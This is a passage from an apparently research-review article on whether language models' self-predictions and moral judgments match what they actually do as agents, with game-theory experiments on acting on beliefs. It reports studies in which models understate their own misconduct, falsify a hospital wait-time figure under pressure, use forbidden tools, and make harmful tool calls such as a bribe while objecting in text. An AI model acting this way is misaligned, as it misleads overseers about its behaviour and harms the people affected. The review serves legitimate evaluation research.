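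A little of the signal may still be specific to the model making the prediction. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' average behaviour, predictions based on the exact questions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly from the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy.

The generic question may also work because the model answers it by simulating itself, particularly if the description of the situation says "you" throughout. To check, the researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person, and the personal and generic questions still differed by only 0.01 in either direction. Models also gave rather different answers to the two questions about the same test item, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.70 depending on the evaluation. If a model answered both questions by simulating itself, its answers would probably correlate more strongly,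 although the denials would hide some of the agreement.

Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar report that their planned claim of no meaningful advantage failed because the interval was too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to report more accurately (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance. Where the frontier models predicted their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better.

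### Flattering answers

Models reliably predict less bad behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On the knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher than the generic agent from a description and 2 points higher from the questions.

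Plain self-reports were on average 19 points lower than the models' actual rates, and 42 points lower for using forbidden tools. In the office scenarios, models read the full situation, including every email, and still predicted misconduct close to 0% of the time, although some measured rates were as high as 85%. Clearer questions could make predictions less accurate. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the overvalued exam answer 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to 0% when the description spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

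The models may not be hiding anything, because "Would you do this?" can be read as a question about policy or about frequency. Many answers to the personal question amounted to "I would not", while answers to the generic question estimated how often a typical assistant gives in. This ambiguity would explain the zeros, but not why models claim to be more accurate than their peers. The bias is also relative to how models judge other agents. When shown the exact questions about lying under pressure, models overestimated their own lying by 15 points and lying by agents in general by 28.

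Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with generic agents after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed beforehand. It still suggests that the warehouse owner would avoid much of the understatement, and lose no accuracy, by asking how often capable AI agents would release the car seats in this situation.

### Teaching a model its own record

Developers could try to train models to have the self-knowledge they lack. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using each model's measured answers to a large set of yes-or-no questions about its behaviour. Each training example contained a few related questions and a prompt to estimate how many times in 100 the model would answer yes to questions like these. The correct response was the model's measured rate of yes answers.

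They scored each model on how well it predicted its own bias towards saying yes, which they measured by wording questions so that the same behaviour sometimes called for a "yes" and sometimes for a "no". This bias varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants helps little in predicting it. On categories of question that the training had left out, the correlation between predicted and measured bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

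The difficulty is that the training also changes the behaviour. Suppose the model releases failed goods in 30% of runs and its developers train it to say so. The weights they adjust also drive its choices, and afterwards it releases failed goods in 25% of runs. Its answer of 30% is now a description of the model before training. The developers could return to the original model, train it on the new figure and repeat until the figure they teach is the one the trained model produces. If y is the rate in the record and f(y) is the model's actual rate after training on that record, they are looking for a fixed point, where

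y = f(y)

If f(y) = 10 + y/2, for example, the successive rates are 30%, 25%, 22.5% and 21.25%, approaching 20%. If a change in the record changed behaviour by a larger amount, the rates would never settle.

Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round of training, which moved Gemma's bias towards yes by 0.05 on average and Llama's by 0.27. They conclude that the trained Llama's predictions partly describe its behaviour before training, but their figures support this better for Qwen 2.5. The trained Qwen's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. For Llama the correlations were 0.74 and 0.93, so its predictions seem to have changed along with its behaviour, much as predictions did in the experiment by Binder and colleagues.

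Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the test of demographic bias, Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41 after training, but the other models' average behaviour also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 looks like self-knowledge. For Llama, the same subtraction leaves 0.09. Training did not consistently help the models predict how sycophantic they would be or how accurately they would answer knowledge questions.

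### Stated preferences that do predict behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute found that models' stated preferences predicted their behaviour much better. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which recipient they preferred in every pair from a list of 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked which of the two a user should give money to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), without being told to act on their preferences.

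The link weakened as the task moved away from giving advice. In one test, the models answered reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate the winnings to a named recipient. Two of the five models did better when they liked the recipient, but one of these improved only from 88.9% for its least favoured recipient to 89.5% for its most favoured. A third tended to do worse when it liked the recipient. On harder tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference, though the test used only ten recipients and could have missed a small one. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences, or that the preferences are shallow associations that do little to drive behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) similarly reports that models have coherent preferences but don't produce better work when offered outcomes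 they prefer.

The donation result's correlation of 0.98 is less remarkable than it sounds, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and the prompt told the models that the decision was subjective. Blandfort and Pawar also object that studies of this kind lack a baseline that predicts a model's behaviour without using data from that model. If all five models liked the same recipients, any one of their rankings would predict the advice of the other four. These objections don't matter to a user who only wants to know what advice a model will give, since the stated preferences predicted it very well.

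How well models' stated preferences predict their choices also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models, first from the model's direct comparisons of the values and then from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. As described earlier, the correlation between the two rankings rose to about 0.7 for one model when it could answer the value questions neutrally, because its weak preferences dropped out. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they chose "depends" or "equal preference" so often that few real choices remained to rank.

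So the 0.7 applies to preferences that the model is willing to commit to and to choices that it can't avoid. Only some of an agent's work is like this. The model in the warehouse has to release the car seats or leave them where they are, but it may be able to postpone the decision by emailing the owner and waiting, much like answering "it depends". Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further away.

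Broader questionnaires predict behaviour less well. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how far 25 models agreed with statements about their dispositions to the advice they gave in scenarios written to match those statements. The self-reports often didn't even show which models had more of a trait. Some mismatches may be reasonable, as when a model that says it favours taking the other person's perspective advises against it because that person's view is harmful. Past choices are apparently a better guide. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices described its later actions substantially better than the preferences it stated.

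### Why the findings differ

Some positive results depend on the model being able to read its earlier answers. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires and then tested them for risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Standard personality questions predicted almost nothing, but questions about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, did much better. Within a single conversation, the correlation between these answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty tasks, about the same as in studies of people. On the implicit-bias task, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes relied on them more.

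When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for most models. It survived for implicit bias and honesty but not for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this difference to how stable each behaviour was. Implicit bias was nearly the same from one conversation to the next, whereas sycophancy changed with whatever the prompt had primed. A model that can see its self-report during the task can follow it like a written plan. Otherwise, the report can match the model's behaviour reliably only if it describes a lasting tendency.

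Separate conversations can't explain everything, since Slama and colleagues used them too. Their models ranked recipients in order of preference, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's models estimated how often they would do something, usually something discreditable. A model has no obvious reason to deny preferring one charity to another, and it can use the same comparison to answer both the preference question and the advice question. It has no comparable way to estimate how often it gives in to users on questions about chemistry.

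Blandfort and Pawar tested this distinction between single answers and rates by repeating Binder and colleagues' training, with 30,000 examples per model. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. The correlation between its self-reported and measured rates barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on single answers rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, and its correlation on rates rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

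Their tentative explanation is that the network already computes a single answer when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to a question about it. No single forward pass contains a rate over hundreds of situations, so the model would have to learn the rate as a separate fact, much as a person might learn from a bank statement how often she eats out.

This is probably only part of the explanation. When models saw the exact test questions, they predicted one question at a time and the researchers averaged the predictions, so the models never had to estimate a rate over many situations. Their predictions were still mediocre, and the training on single answers improved them only from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama and from 0.23 to 0.24 for Qwen. The kind of event may also matter. The third letter of a country's name follows directly from the answer the model is about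 to give, but whether the model will back down after a user objects depends on a later turn and partly on chance, and the honest prediction may be unflattering.

One result from the development data does look like simulation. Models saw the exact knowledge questions and predicted how well another model, named in the prompt, would do on them. Their predictions correlated at 0.21 with that model's scores but at 0.28 with their own. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model starts trying to answer a question when it reads it, and that this attempt affects its prediction about any model. That would be a small-scale version of what Gordon described in people, but the gap is small, and a related self-advantage on the same questions nearly vanished in the held-back data (0.43 for the model's own scores, 0.40 for others'). Judging how hard a question is by trying to answer it is also very different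 from deciding whether to release the car seats. The test with forbidden tools is much closer to that decision, and there predictions about a named model matched that model's behaviour and the predictor's own about equally well.

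## Do models do what they judge right for someone else?

The warehouse owner could ask the model what the manager ought to do with the car seats, instead of asking for a prediction. In the whistleblower study described earlier, models said they would do what they judged right, but they never had to act. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 248 short scenarios in which someone has a reason to break a moral norm.

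In one scenario, Dana works in the administration office of a hospital where the average emergency-room wait this quarter was 38 minutes. The state board pays a bonus for waits below 30 minutes, and the director says the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38 minutes and note which hours staff filled in by hand, adjust those hours and enter 29 minutes, or ask for an extension.

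OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure. In separate conversations that began "You are Dana", it entered the false figure, 29 minutes, in 20 of 32 runs. When mundane details replaced the bonus and the threatened jobs, it no longer entered the false figure in most runs.

The judgment-action gap is the share of cases in which a model takes the action it judged wrong when asked as an observer. Here, a scenario counts towards the gap if the model's judgment is stable and names an acceptable option, but the model chooses the violating option in more than half of the 32 runs. "Judged wrong" is a little strong, because the model only names the right option. If it answers that Dana should ask for an extension and then enters 29 minutes itself, that counts even though it never called entering 29 minutes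 wrong.

OLMo-3 had a gap of 19% on scenarios with a temptation, compared with 10% without that pressure and 58% when the system prompt ordered the violation. Comparing each scenario with its pressure-free version gives an excess of 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 19, so this count barely establishes that the pressure matters.

Reblitz-Richardson also chose the scenarios by looking at how OLMo-3 acted, so the 19% is not the rate at which it contradicts itself in general. Of 208 scenarios in the four main categories, only 74 qualified. OLMo-3 rarely or never broke the norm in 38 others and had no stable judgment in another 74. In the remaining 22, it broke the norm and judged that the person in the story should break it too, so someone who had asked it about Dana would have received an accurate warning.

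The probabilities behind the chosen letters give a more sensitive measure, since they register a shift that is too small to change the majority.

| | Probability of the violating option when acting | Probability when judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pressure | 44% | 26% | 18 points |
| Without the pressure | 28% | 16% | 12 points |

Before rounding, the pressure adds 5.4 points to the difference (interval 2.1 to 8.6). Inconsistent answers could also look like contradictions, and OLMo-3 named a different option 30% of the time when the question about the third person was reworded. But when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the scenarios in which four wordings all produced the same judgment, the 5.4-point excess rose to 7.9, whereas it should have fallen if inconsistent answers were the cause.

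### A considered judgment and an immediate letter

The model explains which option Dana should choose and why before it gives its judgment, but when acting it has to reply with a single letter, so its first token is its choice. This difference in format could account for most of the 12-point gap that exists with nothing at stake.

Subtracting the pressure-free difference removes the effect of reasoning only if reasoning lowers the probability of a violation by the same number of points in both versions. It might instead lower it by the same proportion. In a later experiment, reasoning left OLMo-3 with about 72% of the probability it otherwise gave to the violating option. Applying that figure to the probabilities for acting gives

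with the pressure: 44 × (1 − 0.72) = 12.3 points

without the pressure: 28 × (1 − 0.72) = 7.8 points

Reasoning alone could then produce an excess of about 4.5 points, most of the 5.4 observed, even if the model decided the same way for Dana and for itself. This calculation is rough, because the 72% comes from a comparison with a different writing task rather than with an immediate answer.

A better check removes the reasoning from both acting and judging. When Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 judge with a single letter, as it did when acting, the difference between acting and judging fell to 8.4 points with the pressure and 5.5 without it. The pressure therefore added 3.0 points (interval 0.6 to 5.3). So the unequal chance to reason may account for about half of the difference between acting and judging, and perhaps somewhat less than half of the effect of the pressure. Other details could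 explain part of the change, since the original judgments also averaged over several wordings. The remaining effect of the pressure is small, but it can't come from the model being allowed to reason only when judging.

### The same weights with different training

Reblitz-Richardson used the single-letter version to compare five models on an enlarged set of 586 scenarios. Ordering a model to commit the violation raised the probability of the violation by 50 to 62 percentage points in all five models, so the test could detect a large change. The table gives the effect of ordinary pressure in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

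| Model | All 586 scenarios | The scenarios that tempted that model most |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) | 7.3 (3.3 to 11.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) | 14.3 (11.2 to 17.3) |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−5.4 to 4.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) | 8.3 (−2.8 to 19.5) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) | −0.1 (−5.0 to 4.9) |

Choosing scenarios because a model acted badly in them produces some excess even where the pressure has no effect. Reblitz-Richardson estimated this excess by selecting pressure-free twins in the same way, and subtracted it from the figures in the last column.

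OLMo-3 and Llama show the gap on both measures. The test on all 586 scenarios would have missed effects smaller than about 1 point for Tulu 3, 1.3 points for GPT-OSS and 2 points for Qwen. Qwen's result on its most tempting scenarios is too uncertain to interpret. The average can also be near zero even if the effect is substantial in a few scenarios. All five models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how common the gap is in frontier agents.

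The most informative comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, because Meta and Ai2 post-trained them separately from the same pretrained Llama weights. The pressure moved Meta's model 2.7 points further from its own judgment (interval 1.7 to 3.7). Pretraining therefore can't explain why Meta's model shows the gap and Tulu 3 doesn't. This fits the possibility, raised by Heal's two mechanisms, that post-training can change how a model acts without making the same change to how it describes or judges someone else.

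Tulu 3 showed no gap after only the first stage of its post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the relevant difference probably arises early. Meta and Ai2 used different data, methods and prompt formats, so it is unknown what that difference is. It is also unclear whether Meta's training added a gap or Ai2's removed one. The pretrained Llama seemed to have none, but Reblitz-Richardson could test it only as a plain text predictor, without the special markers that surround messages to a chat model. Tested that way, the finished OLMo-3 appeared more cautious when acting than when judging, the reverse of its behaviour in its normal format.

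In OLMo-3 and Tulu 3, a later training stage that teaches models to prefer better-rated answers made them lean further towards the locally advantageous option when acting than when judging, even with nothing at stake. The shift was 1.1 points for OLMo-3 and 1.7 for Tulu 3. This stage barely changed how much the incentive added, so a test that measured only the reaction to incentives would miss the shift.

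OLMo-3's gap was 22% both in scenarios about harm to an absent person and in scenarios about honesty. But there were so few scenarios of each kind that the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points or more. Models might still contradict themselves less when the violation would hurt someone, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests.

### What reasoning before acting changes

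If a lack of reasoning contributes to the gap, the gap should shrink when the model reasons before it acts. Reblitz-Richardson asked the two models that showed the gap to think about what was at stake, in up to 512 tokens, and then choose. To separate the effect of moral reasoning from that of writing more, he also had the models restate the situation in detail without evaluating it, with the same limit.

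Reasoning lowered the probability of the violating option by 35 points for Llama and 7.7 for OLMo-3. These sizes aren't comparable, because Llama finished its reasoning in 90% of runs and OLMo-3 in 8%. In the remaining runs, the experimenter cut the reasoning off and forced an answer. Cutting off OLMo-3's restatement in the same way slightly raised the probability of a violation, so the interruption doesn't explain the improvement from reasoning. Just beginning OLMo-3's restatement with a sentence that named the moral norm produced about a third of the benefit of reasoning (interval 18% to 64%).

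The models also violated norms less often after reasoning when nothing was at stake, and the proportional reduction was nearly the same as under pressure. Llama's probability of a violation fell to 30% of its comparison level under pressure and 32% without it, and OLMo-3's fell to 72% and 73%. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce violations generally, though a moderate additional effect on how the models respond to pressure could have gone undetected.

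In *Pseudo-deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found that across 4,941 scenarios, the gap between the values models stated and the dialogue they wrote persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly. Their study compared broad values with free text, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's more encouraging result came from comparing judgments and choices about the same case. The two findings are compatible if reasoning about a particular decision helps more than reasoning in general, but neither study tests that explanation.

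The warehouse owner could use the model's considered opinion of what the manager should do to predict what an agent will do. The prediction is likely to be more accurate if the agent thinks about the stakes before each tool call than if it acts immediately.

### When following the rule harms someone

In most of the scenarios, the option that follows the norm is also the less harmful one, so a model that moves towards it after reasoning might be trying to avoid harm or just following the rule. Suppose the shipping system's rules forbid stopping a lorry without a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor can't reply before the faulty car seats reach a customer. The model can obey the rule and let the seats arrive, stop the lorry openly without approval, or message the supervisor, which follows the rule but won't prevent the delivery.

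Reblitz-Richardson tested 264 scenarios with this structure. Reasoning lowered OLMo-3's probability of breaking the rule to protect the third party by 7.6 points, about as much as it lowered the probability of a violation in the main experiment. The probability of simply following the rule rose by more, 12.3 points, because OLMo-3 also became less likely to contact the approver.

Llama's probability of breaking the rule, by contrast, fell by only 5 points, about a seventh of the earlier effect, and it mostly switched to contacting the approver. This could mean it gave some weight to the third party's loss. However, the two sets of scenarios differ in more than whether the rule protects anyone, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

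GPT-OSS-20B, which had shown no gap without reasoning, chose to protect the third party in 54% of 258 scenarios when it had to answer immediately, but in 25% after its usual reasoning. In 44 scenarios it switched directly between breaking the rule and following it, and in 42 of those it switched to following it. When the model was asked separately for a reasoned judgment, that judgment matched its reasoned action rather than its immediate one in 25 of the 31 cases that could distinguish them.

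So after reasoning, GPT-OSS's actions were mostly consistent with its own judgment, but not with that of the one human reviewer, Reblitz-Richardson, who chose to protect the third party in nine of ten cases. Ten cases and one reviewer are too few to settle what was right, and departures from the rule were unusually easy to defend in this set because they were all open and required no sacrifice from the agent. Even so, a small gap between a model's judgment and its actions evidently doesn't mean that it acts well. An owner who found that the model did exactly what it recommended for the manager would still have to ask whether she agreed with the recommendation.

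### Counting reversals

George Strakhov and Claude (the AI model, credited as second author) found a much larger discrepancy in *When Agents Act* (2025). They gave nine models the same AI-ethics dilemmas in two forms, one that discussed what an agent should do and one that put the model in the situation with tools it could call. According to Reblitz-Richardson, 47.6% of 351 paired choices reversed between the two forms.

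Strakhov and Claude counted changes in either direction as reversals, so models didn't necessarily act against their own moral judgment nearly half the time. The models became more cautious when acting in 48.5% of reversals and bolder in 36.5%. If a model recommended overriding someone's decision and then held back, that would count as a reversal, but it would count towards the judgment-action gap only if holding back were the violation.

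They also drew only one answer in each form, with a setting that left a good deal to chance. Suppose that a dilemma has two options and the model chooses the first with probability p, whether it is discussing the dilemma or acting. The probability that two independent answers differ is

2p(1 − p)

If p is 0.6, that is 48%, even though the form of the question has no effect. Strakhov and Claude didn't repeat the same question to measure how often answers changed by chance, so it is unclear how much of their 47.6% comes from the switch to acting. Reblitz-Richardson's 19% depends on a majority of 32 runs and counts only moves towards the violation. But Strakhov and Claude recorded tool calls, which are closer to what the warehouse agent does than choosing a letter.

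*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares models with people on a third measure, the correlation between the values they report and the values that guide their choices across many scenarios. The correlation was about 0.3 for models and 0.4 for people. A low correlation means that questionnaire answers predict choices poorly, but it doesn't measure how often a model or person chose an option they had judged wrong in that case.

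### Promises and objections

A general promise can be even less informative than a judgment about a specific case. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. In the same conversation, each model then made a decision in a regulated field and had its choice challenged. A separate model rated how firmly each had promised to comply.

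Every promise in every run received one of the top two ratings out of five. When the prompt described the agent as committed to compliance and gave it memories of resisting pressure, GLM-5.3-Flash still broke the rule under pressure in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9%. Without that material, Gemma broke the rule in 8.8% of runs. The ratings therefore couldn't distinguish a more compliant agent from a less compliant one.

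The promise was still in the conversation when the model made its choice, so lack of access to it can't explain these failures. But Kang and colleagues didn't ask the models which option was right in each case, so some may have broken a rule because they misunderstood it. In a 2026 discussion of models that sabotage work and commit other misconduct, Anthropic points out that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and acts anyway. A general promise followed by a violation doesn't show which of these happened.

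An objection to the particular request is better evidence that the model recognised the problem. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models office tools and asked them to do clearly wrong things, such as filtering out female job applicants. The requests used five languages and various kinds of social pressure. In 16,822 cases, the model made a non-empty tool call that could change something. In 8.57% of these, a judge model found that the harmful call came with a refusal or an ethical objection. In one case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

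These roughly 1,440 cases make up under 1% of the roughly 194,000 trials, since the models usually made no such call. They are also concentrated in a few models. About 600 come from Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size and from the same family as a model that showed the gap in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no calls of the relevant kind, so the trials can't show whether they would object while acting.

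The rate is uncertain because the label is hard to apply. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and found that only two-thirds of those the judge had put in this category belonged there. The judge also missed some that did belong. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. The judge read the model's final text alongside all its calls, so some objections may have come after the harmful call, too late to prevent it.

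Bonás and colleagues later replayed the calls in a simulated company, and 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed the company's records or settings. Someone reading only the text would have thought the model had declined. An instruction to consider requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, along with smaller changes to the system prompt, reduced the overall rate of harmful action from 13.6% to 2.8%. If the warehouse model can object to shipping the car seats and release them anyway, its owner also needs the shipping system to block any consignment that failed inspection.

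## Do models act on their own predictions of other agents?

An agent that deals with other agents also has to use its predictions about them. Suppose a model runs a warehouse, another AI agent runs the one next door, and each has to arrange transport for the same afternoon without knowing what the other will do. Booking half of a shared lorry saves the model £400 if its neighbour books the other half. Otherwise the lorry won't run, and the model saves nothing. Booking its own van saves the model £300 whatever the neighbour does.

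| The model books | Neighbour books half the lorry | Neighbour books a van |
|---|---|---|
| Half the lorry | £400 | £0 |
| A van | £300 | £300 |

In a separate conversation, the model puts the chance that the neighbour will cooperate by booking half the lorry at 70%. The expected savings are then

lorry: 0.7 × £400 + 0.3 × £0 = £280

van: £300

The van is the model's best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff given its belief about the other player. The lorry is better only above 75%, because at 75% its expected payoff equals the van's (0.75 × £400 = £300).

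If the model books the lorry anyway, it may not have acted on the 70% figure. If it was acting on 80% instead, the lorry's expected saving was £320 and booking it made sense. The model may also have miscalculated, for instance by checking only that cooperation was more likely than not. Or it may have worked out that the van was worth £20 more and then failed to use the result. An experimenter can narrow this down by putting the 70% into the prompt, which removes doubt about the belief, and then adding the two expected savings, which removes the need to calculate.

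The table also leaves out any concern the model might have for the neighbour. If the model valued each pound the neighbour saved at ten pence, the lorry would be worth £317 to it and the van £309. Experimenters usually try to exclude such concern by telling the model to maximise its own points, and varying the payoffs helps to show whether that instruction works.

### Predicting a move without answering it

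Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and will do. Most tests of it ask a model questions about a story. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call success on such tests literal theory of mind, because it requires only predicting someone else accurately. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the other agent. People who can predict an opponent usually use the prediction, so psychologists rarely need to test the two separately. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of language models.

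In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned one point, a draw nothing and a loss minus one. Regret is how many fewer points per round a player earns than the best possible strategy would, and random play has a regret of 1. The researchers also asked the models to predict the opponent's moves and calculated the regret of a player who always chose the winning reply to those predictions.

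| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 correctly predicted its opponent's move in more than 90% of rounds but did little better than a player choosing at random. Random play is the equilibrium strategy because no opponent can exploit it, and the model's training data very probably included this fact. But against an opponent who always chooses rock, always playing paper does better.

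An obvious remedy is to have the model predict the opponent's move just before choosing its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this social chain-of-thought prompting. Riemer and colleagues tried it on Mixtral. The predictions in its prompt were 92% correct, but its regret was still 0.643. When they gave Llama-3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 with a reminder to maximise its reward. The learning program did better than that without being given any information about its opponent.

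Llama-3's prompt included the opponent's move, so a mistaken belief about that move can't explain these losses. The model seems to have had trouble reasoning from the payoffs. When the researchers deleted the record of earlier rounds but kept the opponent's move and the payoffs, its regret rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play. Deleting the payoffs and keeping the record lowered its regret to 0.103. The model was apparently copying moves that had worked in earlier rounds.

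That may also explain the last row of the table. The distilled model, a small one trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly but predicted its opponent rather badly. Riemer and colleagues found this puzzling. But a player can notice that paper keeps winning and go on playing it without predicting the opponent's next move. If the model did this, we can learn little about how it chooses from its predictions, whether or not they are right. The method has limits. Against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's own, the distilled model's regret was 0.906.

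### Supplying the belief

These models are old, and most of them chose without reasoning first. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested newer ones. To separate beliefs from best responses, they told each model in the prompt what to expect of its opponent. In one of their games, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and would get 39 shekels. Someone who expects the other to reason this far should ask for 18, and so on. The researchers told each model how many steps of this reasoning its opponent would take and checked whether it chose the best response.

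Most models did so even when the opponent reasoned several steps ahead, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did clearly better than the rest. The models also coped with a payoff table the researchers had made up, so they weren't just recalling textbook answers. They did worse in the beauty contest, where players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. With a fraction of two-thirds and a starting guess of 50, the successive answers are 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. Many wrong answers were close, and widening the accepted margin from 5% to 10% of the target often improved the scores considerably. In terms of the lorry example, these models had the belief and used it, but miscalculated.

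In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues instead inferred models' reasoning from their choices. For 22 models in 13 games, they estimated how many steps of reasoning about the opponent best explained each model's moves and, separately, how reliably the model chose the better option given its beliefs. The second estimate matters because a model that books the lorry in four runs out of ten may have the right belief but choose erratically when the options are only £20 apart.

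Depth of reasoning depended heavily on the game. OpenAI's o1 scored 4.74 in a purely competitive game and 0.14 in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both would gain from cooperating. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.08 in the competitive game and 2.72 in the prisoner's dilemma. A low score in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily mean shallow thinking, because the method assumes that players want only their own points. A model that cooperated out of concern for the other player would look like one that hadn't thought about the game. Jia and colleagues also found that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.

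### Reading the belief from inside the network

The probability a model states when asked may differ from the one it represents when it chooses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for beliefs in the internal activity of three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The models played repeated two-by-two games, a form of poker, and a word game in which one player hides that they don't know the word. The researchers trained probes, like those used in the planning experiments, to recover facts a player would have to infer, such as how often the opponent chose each action. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers.

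The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent. If the models based their choices on this belief, those choices should have moved towards what they would do against such an opponent. In the two-by-two games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For GPT-OSS-20B at poker, the result was close to chance.

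The order of the options was part of the problem. The models often gave the best response to the decoded belief a probability above 90% when it was listed first, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was listed second. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the models more likely to pick the second action when it was the better one, but did not reliably raise their winnings.

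As in the planning experiments, the probes may have used information in the prompt, here the record of play, to make an estimate that the model itself never makes. The intervention may likewise have changed activity that the model doesn't use to choose its moves. In the two-by-two games, the models also had to reply with a single letter.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared choices before and after reasoning. They put GPT-OSS-20B in a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. There was no other player, so the beliefs concerned the model's own position, the key and the door. They defined the belief-action gap as

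gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

with both expectations taken over the belief decoded from the network. In the lorry example, the gap would be £20. The researchers inferred the value of each position from the moves the model tended to make.

The model's moves fitted its decoded belief better after it had reasoned, even though that belief became less precise. Across 3,194 decisions, the gap between the two averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after reasoning. A probe identified the model's exact position in 34.8% of unfamiliar cases before reasoning and 13.1% after it.

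The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values were poor. They predicted 29.2% of the model's immediate moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, and 45.2% of its moves after reasoning. Some of the gap before reasoning may come from a bad estimate of the model's values. Three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe don't depend on those values. In each, the model correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked a direction, and then chose that direction.

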